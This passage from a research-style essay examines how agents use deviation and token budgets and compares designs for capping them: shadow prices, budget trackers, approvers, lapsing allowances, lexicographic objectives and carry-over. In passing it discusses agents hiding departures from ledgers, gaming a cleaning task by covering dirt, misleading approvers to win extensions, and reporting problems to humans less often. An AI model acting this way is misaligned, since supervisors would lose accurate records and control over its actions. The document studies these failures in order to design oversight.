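Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, also changed the cap to see how their program would respond. The program learns to choose among ready-made controllers. In one test, it uses the day's weather forecast to pick one of eight thermostat schedules for a simulated building. The goal is to save energy while keeping average discomfort within 10 kelvin-hours a day. (A room that spends five hours 2 degrees outside the comfort range adds 10 kelvin-hours.) In the other test, it picks one of six controllers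 to bring a drone to a height of one meter. The goal is to keep the drone close to its target while keeping average overshoot within 1.75 centimeters.

Before each choice, the program estimates the cost it would incur if it ignored the cap. If the estimate exceeds the cap, the program adds a charge just large enough to bring the estimate down to the cap; otherwise it adds none. The next table shows average use after 20,000 simulated days or flights. The loss measures energy use or tracking error on a scale from 0 to 1, and the shadow prices use the same scale for cost.

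| Test | Cap | Average use | Lowest possible loss under the cap | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 2 kelvin-hours | Within 2 percent of the cap | 0.127 | 0.34 |
| Building | 30 kelvin-hours | Within 2 percent of the cap | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Drone | 0.5 cm | Within 0.05 cm of the cap | 0.292 | 6.04 |
| Drone | 2 cm | About 2 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 |

When capped at 20 kelvin-hours, the building program also ended within 2 percent of the cap. It exceeded each of these caps at first, while it was learning how many kelvin-hours the schedules used, before settling near them. Without a cap, it would have averaged 34.9 kelvin-hours, so every cap was binding. The drone program used the full 2 centimeters it was allowed, even though the shadow price at that limit was 55 times lower than at 0.5 centimeters. The boundary theorem predicts this for a reward maximizer.

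Pandit and colleagues built their method to make the estimated cost equal any binding cap, so these results show that it works as designed, not that agents develop this behavior on their own. But unlike the method of Fan and colleagues, the program never raises its costs just to reach the cap, and it would stay below the cap if more discomfort saved no energy.

Pandit and colleagues also limited the charge to 0.1 while keeping the building's cap at 10 kelvin-hours. Discomfort then stayed near 29 kelvin-hours, almost three times the cap. Since 0.1 is the shadow price at a cap of 30 kelvin-hours, the program behaved almost as if that were its cap. A designer who sets a charge without knowing the shadow price can also set it too low to enforce the intended cap.

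The cap applies to the average over days or flights, so a single day or flight can exceed it. Two competing methods base their penalty on a running total of past overuse and underuse, so underuse in some rounds can offset overuse in others. Their total overuse, counting only the rounds in which the program's policy exceeded the cap, was 6 to 9 times that of the method they were compared with.

### Searches left unused

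Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave language model agents hard questions to research on the web. An agent could search or open a page, and each tool had its own budget of calls. A run ended when the agent answered or used up either budget. The table gives averages per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Budget per tool | Tracker | Correct answers | Searches | Pages opened | Cost |
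|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3 percent | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5 percent | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6 percent | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8 percent | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

With a budget of 100 searches per question, the agent left about 86 unused on average. Liu and colleagues explain that it stopped because it assessed its answer as good enough or because it was stuck, and that it had no information about how much budget was left.

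The tracker in the last row shows the agent, after every tool call, how many calls it has used and how many remain. With the tracker and a budget of 10, the agent did about as well as it did with a budget of 100 and no tracker, and it made 40 percent fewer searches. This is a gain in efficiency, as Liu and colleagues say. But when the budget was 10 in both cases, the agent used more of it with the tracker than without, making 8 percent more searches and opening 82 percent more pages.

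The tracker's message also contained the instruction to "make the best use of the available resources", and the first message included advice on how to spend at different budget levels. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the budget from the effect of being encouraged to use it.

Some of the unused searches would have been worth making. Liu and colleagues also built a larger system that plans its searches, checks its answers and starts new attempts until one of the budgets runs out. With 100 calls per tool, it answered 24.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 18.7 percent for a version that stopped at the first answer it had verified.

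By contrast, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Spend Less, Reason Better* that agents often exhaust their tokens and tool calls on redundant steps, though they base this on earlier studies rather than their own measurements. Both patterns can occur in the same agent, because an agent that doesn't track its budget may stop too early on one question and run out on the next.

Their remedy makes the agent more selective as its budget shrinks. The agent scores each possible line of inquiry and raises the score to the power 1/r, where r is the fraction of the budget that remains. It then picks a line at random, with probabilities proportional to the results. If two lines score 0.8 and 0.4, the agent picks the higher-scoring one 67 percent of the time with a full budget, 80 percent with half left and 94 percent with a quarter left. On four sets of questions, this method with a small budget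 did better than independent parallel attempts with four times the resources.

### Hopeless tasks

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* whether agents can tell how much more budget they will need to finish a task. They first recorded runs without a budget limit. Then they replayed each run to the same model, stopping after every step to ask how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repair and running a warehouse.

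In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, after 60 percent of the budget was gone, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70 percent of the time. They usually did not predict failure until the last fifth of the run. Ending each run as soon as the model predicted that the task was impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

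The agents in the recorded runs were bad at judging what they still needed. They had no budget constraint, so they weren't disregarding a limit when they kept going. The same misjudgment would matter for a deviation allowance. The executor described earlier plans to use an average of 7.67 units under a cap of 10, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and overruns in 1 percent of runs. If it underestimates the deviation it will use by 1 unit, it averages 8.67 units and overruns in 9 percent of runs.

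Training helped with some of this. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on the box-pushing puzzles. Its accuracy at judging whether it could still succeed rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent after training on worked examples. Its estimated ranges for its remaining budget use contained the true value 10.5 percent of the time before training, and 47 percent after worked examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely, because the model either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. On a different task, trained models scored only 17 to 36 percent of what they had scored on the first one.

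### Agents that approve their own extensions

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes several attempts to limit an agent's token use. Ramp sells software for managing company spending, so it has a commercial interest in finding that agents need outside spending controls. It had GPT-5.4 fix software bugs with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. It also added a live counter to the agent's prompt, with a warning that going over budget would fail the task.

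The counter had no noticeable effect on spending or success. No agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several model families. Ramp then told the agent that its grade would fall as it used more tokens, but this changed nothing either. Ramp also gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent never used in over 5,000 turns.

The tracker used by Liu and colleagues did change behavior, but they encouraged their agent to make full use of its budget, and it used more. Ramp wanted its agent to spend less. The tasks, models and instructions also differed, so comparing the tests doesn't show why the results differed. Together they give a designer little reason to expect that showing an executor its allowance will make it use less.

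In Ramp's next test, an agent that ran out of tokens had to either approve more for itself or end its work. It approved more 97 percent of the time when the prompt presented approval as the default, and 79 percent when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. The high rates are unsurprising, because ending the work meant failing the task and the agent had no reward for stopping. The 18-point difference between the prompts is more informative, because only the wording changed.

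Ramp also tested a separate model as the approver. It saw the task and a record of the work so far, such as the files changed and the tests run, but not the agent's own assessment. It earned 1 point for approving a run that went on to succeed, nothing for approving one that failed, and half a point for refusing, so it should have approved whenever the chance of success was above one half. Ramp tried six models as approvers on 100 tasks, half of which would succeed with more tokens.

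| What the approver saw in addition to the record | Correct decisions, lowest and highest of the six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 to 67 percent |
| A note that about half of such runs succeed | 52 to 62 percent |
| The chance of success for this task | 100 percent |
| Good advice from a "colleague" | 64 to 100 percent |
| Bad advice from a "colleague" | 6 to 52 percent |

Approving every request would have been right half the time, so most of these models added little. Ramp writes that four of the six approved almost every request, but its accuracy figures imply that each of the six approved between 53 and 59 percent. Their difficulty was predicting success, since they all decided correctly when they were given the odds. The results with bad advice suggest that an executor could mislead an approver by arguing for its own extension.

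### Inattention and restraint

Liu and colleagues' agent stopped without knowing how much of its budget was left, and it gave worse answers than it could have, so its 86 unused searches don't show that it was being careful with the budget. Adding a line to the prompt can also remove this kind of slack, as the tracker partly did. An executor that leaves allowance unused because it values leaving things alone should do so even when it knows exactly how much it has left.

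Tokens and searches also differ from side effects, because they are resources for doing the work, and an agent can use more of them without changing anything outside the task. An agent allowed 100 tool calls can delete a database with the first and leave the rest unused, or it can use every token it has without departing from the plan. The warehouse task of Lin and colleagues is closer to a test of side effects, because the agent commits money and storage space, but buying and storing goods is the task itself. None of these experiments with language model agents sets an allowance for side effects and then varies it.

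Agents may not always ignore their budgets. Ramp suggests that language models do so because training never rewarded them for being frugal. If that is right, training against a deviation cap could teach a model to take the cap into account without teaching it to leave any of it unused. The model might then use the whole cap, as the building program did. The teacher agent that learned to send empty messages is a small example of a language model trained under a cap. It used most of its divergence budget, although its network's rate of use was already high at the start.

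### Tests for exhaustion

To test whether an executor uses its allowance because it is available, a designer can raise the cap on the same tasks and check whether the executor uses more. The results above already allow a rough comparison.

| Agent | Change in cap | Extra use per extra unit of cap |
|---|---|---|
| Building program | 20 to 30 kelvin-hours | About 1 |
| Search agent without tracker | 10 to 30 searches | 0.30 |
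| Search agent without tracker | 30 to 100 searches | 0.007 |

The second row shows how this test can mislead. The search agent didn't know its budget, but it made more searches when its cap rose from 10 to 30 because the lower cap had cut off its longer runs. The test therefore needs caps well above what the executor would use without a cap.

Even then, different executors can produce the same numbers. The next table shows how many units four executors would use in the five-departure example if software blocked any departure that would exceed the cap.

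| Executor | Cap of 4 | Cap of 7 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 14 | Cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer that knows its cap | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Ignores its cap and tries A to E in order | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Ignores its cap and tries only A, B and C | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Saves at least 90 minutes with the least deviation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The maximizer and the executor that tries everything use the same amount of deviation under every cap. A log of blocked attempts can help tell them apart, because a maximizer that knows its cap has no reason to try a departure that would exceed it. The designer can also enforce the same cap in two groups of runs and tell the agent the cap in only one group. An executor that ignores its cap should behave the same in both.

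Comparing runs in which the executor is told the cap with runs in which it isn't also helps to interpret bunching just under the cap. Some bunching is inevitable if software blocks overruns, because runs that would have gone over stop at the cap. But suppose the cap is 10, and 60 percent of runs use 7 units or fewer when the executor isn't told the cap. If only 30 percent do when it is told, then telling the executor the cap has led it to use more. This test works only for a cap on each run, because an executor whose average is capped may never finish a run exactly at the cap.

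A surge near the end, like the federal spending rush in the last week of September, is a less reliable sign that an agent is using its whole allowance. The executor with one unit of allowance and three steps always uses the unit, but shows no late surge. It uses the unit at the first step in 37.5 percent of runs, and at the second and third in about 31 percent each. The average gain from using the unit does fall, from 0.81 at the first step to 0.75 at the second and 0.5 at the third. A supervisor should therefore check whether late departures are worth less than early ones, as well as whether there are more of them. A surge can also have a legitimate cause, such as problems that tend to appear in final testing.

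The most direct test of how much an agent gains from the last units it uses is to lower the cap by a few units, run the same tasks again and compare the results. For the drone, raising the cap from 0.5 to 1.75 centimeters lowers the smallest possible loss by 0.168, but raising it from 1.75 to 2 lowers the loss by only 0.009 more. A supervisor who saw these figures might well decide to lower the cap to 1.75 centimeters.

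Chance can easily hide such small differences in the results of language model agents. The search agent's accuracy rose from 10.5 to 12.6 percent when its budget went from 30 to 100, although it made on average only half a search more per question. The margin of error on the second figure is 1.2 points, so much of this rise may be luck. The benefit of an extra backup that raises a migration agent's chance of success from 99 to 99.1 percent would be even harder to measure. The designer would need about 75,000 runs with the backup and another 75,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

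A designer can avoid most of these runs by adding optional departures with obvious value to a test task. For example, the task could offer a change like departure E, which saves one minute and uses 4 units. If the executor takes it whenever it fits under the cap but skips it when each unit carries a small penalty, the executor is probably using its allowance for any departure that brings a benefit.

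## Designs that give no reward for unspent allowance

An executor that knows its allowance needs a reason to leave part of it unused. A designer could provide one by rewarding every unit left at the end of a task, but this would also reward the executor for hiding deviations so that they don't count, doing less of the job than its supervisor wants, or hoarding allowance for later. Giving no reward for unspent allowance avoids creating these incentives, but it also removes the executor's reason to leave any unused.

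### What a payment changes

The executor with one unit of allowance and three steps shows how much a reward for unspent allowance can increase saving. Without the reward, its thresholds for gains between 0 and 1 are 0.625 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0 at the third, so it always uses the unit.

Suppose the supervisor pays 0.3 if the unit is unspent at the end. At the third step, the executor now accepts only a gain above 0.3. Such gains come up 70 percent of the time and average 0.65, so reaching the third step with the unit is worth 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.545. That is the threshold for the second step, and the same calculation gives 0.65 for the first. The unit goes unspent if all three gains fall below their thresholds, which happens in about 11 percent of runs (0.65 × 0.545 × 0.3).

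The average gain for the task falls from 0.695 to 0.678, so the supervisor loses about 0.16 of gain for each unit left unused. That is worthwhile if a unit of deviation does 0.3 of harm. A larger reward leaves more units unused, but it can easily be too large. With a reward of 0.6, the executor leaves the unit unused in 30 percent of runs, and with a reward of 1 it never uses the unit.

A reward of 0.3 per unused unit of allowance leads to the same choices as a penalty of 0.3 per used unit, because the total rewards differ only by a constant. Rewarding unspent allowance therefore brings back the problems of impact penalties.

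Without a reward for unspent allowance, agents may not learn restraint. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on system administration and customer service tasks and rewarded only the outcome. The agents solved the tasks, but in nearly every run they broke rules that didn't affect the outcome, such as not acting before checking a precondition. With a penalty for each violation, they almost stopped breaking the rules and still usually succeeded. These rules were prohibitions rather than allowances, but the outcome-only training likewise gave no reward for restraint.

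### What the executor gains by hiding departures

Even when unspent allowance earns no reward, an executor can gain by hiding departures, because each unit it hides leaves room under the cap for another. The table shows how many minutes' worth of reward the executor in the five-departure example would gain if it could hide all its departures.

| Cap | Gain from hiding, no payment | Gain from hiding, 3 minutes paid per unused unit |
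|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 26 |
| 20 | 0 | 26 |

With a cap of 20, all five departures fit, so hiding them gains nothing unless the supervisor rewards unspent allowance. With a cap of 4, hiding is worth 20 minutes even without that reward. The incentive to hide departures therefore disappears only if the cap is loose and unspent allowance brings no reward.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's auditors, estimates that 22 percent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries. The two studies that had tested whether such rewards discourage reporting found no link, though experts suspected that they do. According to Insurance Journal (2012), several of the experts thought workers would stay silent mainly when an injury was minor or easy to hide and the reward was large. Many of an executor's departures are also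 minor or easy to hide.

Later evidence doesn't settle the question. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes an insurance incentive for farms that reduced injury claims, but not claims for injuries that kept people off work for 30 days or more. This pattern would appear if farmers skipped minor claims. But in a survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters, included in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023), rewards for having no injuries were associated with more reporting, and discipline for injured workers was associated with less.

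Outright fraud also happens. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports that a jury convicted a former safety manager of falsifying injury records at three nuclear plants to collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses.

Removing the payment doesn't ensure that anyone reports, though. In the studies that Kyung and colleagues reviewed, 20 to 91 percent of workers hadn't reported their injuries or illnesses, often because reporting took time or the injury seemed minor. Something similar may happen in training. The agents in *Avalon-M1* (2026), which learned from collective rewards, kept refusing to approve an unsafe product or join a cyberattack, but in two of three test scenarios they reported the problem to humans less often as training went on. One hypothesis is that training never rewarded reporting, although the experiments don't isolate the cause.

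Hiding may also be easier to learn than restraint. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a cleaning agent that can improve its score by covering dirt. Covering dirt takes one action, which random exploration finds easily, while taking it to the bin takes a sequence of actions. The proposed remedy is to penalize the agent for every step on which it covers dirt. This works only if the designer can detect the covering.

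A supervisor therefore needs a record that the executor doesn't write. In the design by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, trusted software classifies each action by its tool and request, and counts any action it can't identify at the highest rate that might apply. Such a record makes it less dangerous to reward unspent allowance, and all the designs below that give no such reward, except the approver, also depend on one.

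### Allowance that lapses at every checkpoint

A supervisor can divide a task into periods, give the executor a small allowance for each, and cancel whatever remains when a period ends. Cancelling the remainder matters most for an agent that runs for months, because it could otherwise save up its allowance for one large departure, as Cohen and colleagues' agent with a lifetime cap could. If the allowance expires every day, the agent can use only one day's worth at a time.

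When unspent allowance lapses at each checkpoint, the executor rushes to use it beforehand. Suppose the executor in the three-step case works through two such periods, with one unit for each. It gains 1.39 on average, compared with 1.48 if it could use both units at any time during the six steps. It uses two units either way, so lapsing reduces the average gain by 6 percent without reducing deviation. In 53 percent of runs, the executor reaches the last step of at least one period with its unit unspent and uses it on whatever is available, however small the gain.

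Letting unused allowance lapse also limits each period without usefully limiting the total. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a campaign paced over three periods, a budget that reset each period let 72 percent of the campaign through. They also tried a single budget for the whole campaign, set at 1.5 times the tolerated exposure, and describe the result as "an outage or a no-op". Limiting each step can likewise fail to limit harm over a whole run. *G-CARB* (2026) reports tests, built to expose this kind of failure, in which few individual steps were harmful but whole runs still did harm.

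### Breaking ties toward less deviation

A designer can also keep the cap and require the executor to choose the plan with the least deviation among those with equal reward. This doesn't reduce the reward. If departure E saved no time, an executor with a cap of 14 would leave it out and finish with 4 units unused. An ordinary maximizer might or might not include it.

Researchers call this a *lexicographic* order, after the way dictionaries sort words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives training methods that maximize one reward and then maximize a second without giving up any of the first. It proves that these methods converge to lexicographically optimal policies.

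As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out, even the smallest gain in the first aim outweighs a large gain in the second under such an order. In the real example, E saves a minute, so the executor chooses E and uses 4 more units. Exact ties are rare when an agent estimates its chances of success to several decimal places, so the rule would almost never apply.

A designer can treat policies as tied when their rewards are close, then choose among them by a second aim. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) uses this approach to make agents robust to disturbances. The designer seeks the most robust policy whose reward is within a stated tolerance of the best possible. If the second aim is instead to minimize deviation, with a cap of 10 units and a tolerance of 5 minutes, the executor needs at least 114 of the possible 119 minutes. It takes A, B and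 C and leaves 3 units unused.

But the tolerance is relative to the best result available, which depends on the cap. Suppose the cap is 60 and departure F, which saves 500 minutes and uses 40 units, is available. The best result now saves 620 minutes, and coming within 5 minutes of it takes at least 47 units of deviation. An executor with a wide tolerance still deviates more when the cap is higher.

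An executor that ranks plans by recorded deviation also has a small incentive to hide departures. It gets no reward for unspent allowance, but between two equally good plans it prefers the one with less recorded deviation.

### A fixed target first, then the least deviation

If the supervisor can say how much is enough, the executor can aim for that amount and then minimize deviation. With a target of 90 minutes, it uses 4 units under any cap of at least 4. It has no reason to choose even F, because minutes beyond the target add no reward. No other design here keeps the amount of deviation independent of the cap without someone reviewing each departure.

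The target can be a probability. If the migration agent that made five backups instead had to reach a 99 percent chance of keeping at least one, and then deviate as little as possible, it would make only two backups, using 4 units.

This design fails when the supervisor picks the wrong target. If the target is 101 minutes instead of 100, the executor needs 7 units instead of 4. A supervisor would probably give up one minute to avoid using 3 more units, but the executor can't make that trade. It also has no preference between adding C and adding D, because both use 3 units, although C saves 11 minutes more. Giving it a third aim, to save more time, would fix that. If the target is out of reach, say 125 minutes when only 120 are available, an executor that gets as close as it can is a maximizer again.

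These designs are also harder to train. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning uses to calculate a state's value from the states that follow it, doesn't apply to earlier methods of this kind. Those methods came without guarantees, and some agents never reached the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a different algorithm, but claim only that it has the potential to solve these problems. One difficulty is that the executor needs to know its progress as well as the state of the task. In the example, it should stop if it has saved 100 minutes but carry on if it has saved 60.

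One could also reverse the order, as in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), where an agent first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations of a norm and only then considers reward. The paper rejects penalties for the reason Hobson gave, that a large enough reward could outweigh them. This order is sensible for norms that nobody should break, but it is useless most of the time for a deviation allowance. An executor that can finish by following the plan would make no departures and so save no time, even though the supervisor granted the allowance because some departures are worth making.

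### Asking an approver for every departure

The supervisor can also give the executor no standing allowance and require it to justify each departure to a separate approver, who may be a person or another model. The executor then has no unspent allowance to hoard or be rewarded for. The approver can also consider harms that the units don't measure. For example, if two departures each count as 1 unit, the approver can refuse the one that removes a backup. It can also allow F if the 500 minutes turn out to be real.

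However, an executor rewarded for minutes saved will ask about E as readily as about A, since asking doesn't reduce its reward. If each request takes five minutes of someone's time, asking about D or E takes more time than the departure saves. Limiting the number of requests would help, but it creates a new allowance that the executor has the same reason to use up.

In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, their system sent 8.7 percent of actions to a human, or about 1.7 per run of 20 actions. A simpler rule, which gave the strictest available treatment to the actions with the highest expected harm, sent 2.5 per run but had fewer runs with a serious failure (5.8 percent instead of 7.0). At two minutes per request, one person working eight hours a day could handle about 138 runs under their system and 95 under the simpler rule. These figures assume that approval prevents 96 percent of failures,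 but the models that Ramp tried as approvers did little better than chance unless someone told them the odds.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use an approver only for what the ordinary budget can't cover. The approver grants a separate exception instead of raising the budget, and the ledger records the exception as approved exposure. Allowing up to 50 exceptions per period let 93 percent of the orders that came after a burst go ahead and added $75,000 of exposure. The simulation can't show that the approvals were wise, because it never counts approved exposure as an overrun.

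### A cap that would be acceptable if fully used

The last design that gives no reward for unspent allowance sets the cap on the assumption that the executor will use all of it, as Google does with its error budgets. A supervisor who would be content with an average of 4 units per task chooses a cap of 4 instead of 10. The supervisor doesn't need to know what the executor wants or how it was trained, and benefits if the executor happens to use less.

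These designs reduce flexibility, which is a drawback because some tasks need 10 units. In the purchasing simulation, this had little effect on ordinary orders, except when a burst used up the budget and held them up until the next period. A budget of half the tolerated exposure let 93 percent of routine orders through. A budget equal to the tolerance let through all routine orders before the burst and 14 percent of the burst. At twice the tolerance, up to 33 percent of runs ended with too much exposure.

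A cap of this kind depends on accurate charges. When the ledger charged half the proper amount for each order, 32 percent of runs exceeded the tolerance, and nothing on the ledger showed it. When it charged four times the proper amount, only 5 percent of the proposed value went through, which any operator would notice. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that charges should err on the high side. Even with each order charged correctly on its own, 59 percent of runs exceeded the tolerance when a shared event reduced how much of every order the company could recover.

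The supervisor can hold back part of the allowance for surprises. The executor might get 7 units to use for any purpose, while the supervisor keeps 3 more to release for something like a missing file. An economic model in Galperti (2015), *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World*, supports this arrangement over more elaborate rules. In the model, a planner must let a better-informed agent divide a fixed income among several goods and savings. The agent undervalues savings, and the planner can set caps and minimum amounts but can't pay the agent for good behavior.

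If the agent's bias toward spending is weak, the planner should cap spending on particular goods, because the caps make spending less attractive and the agent saves more. If the bias is strong, the agent spends anyway, but on a worse mix of goods, so the planner should set only a savings minimum. An executor that gets no reward for unspent allowance has about as strong a bias as possible. Separate caps on money and files won't make it save, though they may still be useful if one kind of departure does more harm than another. The model also assumes that the planner and agent agree on how to divide whatever the agent spends, but an executor and its supervisor may not.

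### Limits for each step

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns a total budget into a limit for each step. Before every action, a filter calculates

limit = (remaining budget) / (remaining steps),

and lowers the result when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action would cost more than the limit, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

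On four simulated driving tasks, adding the filter to a driving policy reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 percent. This comparison doesn't show whether a limit based on the remaining budget works better than a fixed one. A measure of how close the car came to other vehicles or to the edge of the road counted against the budget. The experiments measured collisions and distances, but not how much of the budget the cars used.

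Unspent allowance raises the limits on later steps. With 10 units of allowance and five steps, the limit starts at 2. If the executor uses nothing, the limit rises to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and finally 10. These limits add up to about 22.8, so they don't meet the condition in Tomashevskiy's theorem on total cost. The total used still can't exceed 10, because no step may use more than what is left, as long as a fallback exists that stays within that amount.

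This amounts to a reward only if the executor can learn the rule. Tomashevskiy adds the filter after training, so the driving policy cannot have learned to exploit it. Suppose instead that an executor trains with the filter in place and can make its departures in any order. It takes A and B in the first two steps, but C requires 3 units and the limit is 2. If it does nothing for one step, the limit rises to 3, and it can take C and then D. It has learned to save allowance, but only so that it can use all 10 units by the end.

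The filter also doesn't account for how much time a departure saves. If the executor sees A to E one at a time and can't return to them, the filter blocks C at the third step. The limit then rises to 3, and the filter allows D at the fourth step. The executor uses the same 3 units but saves 4 minutes instead of 15.

Some methods even pay interest. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) lets the agent see its remaining budget, which in the simplest version changes at every step to

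(remaining budget − cost) / γ,

where γ is the factor by which the model discounts each later step. If γ is 0.99, an unspent budget of 10 units grows to 27 after 100 steps. The arithmetic is right for a cap on discounted cost, since a unit used at step 100 counts as only 0.37 units. But a file deleted at step 100 is as lost as one deleted at step 1. A designer who wants to limit actual deviation should leave the discount out.

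### Carrying allowance over to the next task

Carry-over lets an executor keep its unspent allowance for later tasks instead of giving it a reward for saving. It eliminated the September rush in the Justice Department's IT spending, and it can also keep an executor from rushing to use up its allowance if the executor values its later tasks.

Suppose the executor faces the three-step task twice, receives one new unit each time, and may carry an unspent unit from the first task to the second. A second unit would raise its average gain on the second task by 0.5, so carry-over affects its choices in the first task in the same way as a reward of 0.5 for not spending the unit. The executor becomes more selective and saves its unit in 22 percent of runs. Its average gain over both tasks is 1.44, compared with 1.39 when unspent units can't be carried over.

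The agent still uses both units by the end. It spends the saved unit on the second task, which in 22 percent of runs gets twice the deviation its own allowance would permit. Carry-over only moves deviation to the second task, whereas a reward of 0.5 for unspent allowance would have prevented some of it.

Over many tasks this becomes hoarding. Suppose an executor gets 10 units per task, with unlimited carry-over. If it skips D on thirteen tasks, it saves 39 units. Adding the 10 units for the fourteenth task gives it enough for A, B, C and F, which together use 47. It gives up 4 minutes on each of the thirteen tasks to gain 500 minutes on the fourteenth. But the supervisor may have capped each task at 10 units precisely to rule out something as large as F. Limiting the balance to, say, 3 units would prevent most departures of that size and still reduce the rush to use up allowance at the end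 of a task.

Letting unspent allowance carry over to later tasks doesn't change the behavior of an executor rewarded for one task at a time, which uses all of D anyway. If an executor does value later tasks, carry-over gives it a reason to hide its deviations, because any allowance it uses without detection remains available for later tasks.

### Choosing a design

Software can record every dollar spent on the London trip, but there is no natural point at which the traveller is comfortable enough. The best design is a cap that would be acceptable even if the assistant spent all of it. If $2,600 pays for a good trip, the budget should be $2,600, and the assistant can ask for more if the hotel is full. Rewarding the assistant for unspent dollars would also be defensible, since it can't easily hide a purchase, but too large a reward would lead it to book a bad hotel.

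In a software migration, the natural target is for the tests to pass with a stated probability. The agent should meet that target with as little deviation as possible, under a cap in case the target needs far more deviation than expected. Something other than the agent has to keep the ledger, because an agent that minimizes recorded changes has a reason to make unrecorded ones. If the supervisor can't define success in advance, a cap with a tolerance of a few minutes is a reasonable substitute, provided the cap is low enough to exclude departures like F.

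A cap on deviations is of little use when nobody can measure them reliably, as when an agent writes to customers on a company's behalf. An approver is then the better choice if requests to deviate are few enough for someone to read. If there are too many, the supervisor should narrow the job until the approver can keep up, or have the agent follow the plan and stop when it can't.

For an agent that runs for months, any of these designs needs an allowance that expires regularly and a separate limit on the total. The supervisor should expect a small rush to use what remains before each deadline, and can reduce the harm by keeping each period's allowance small.
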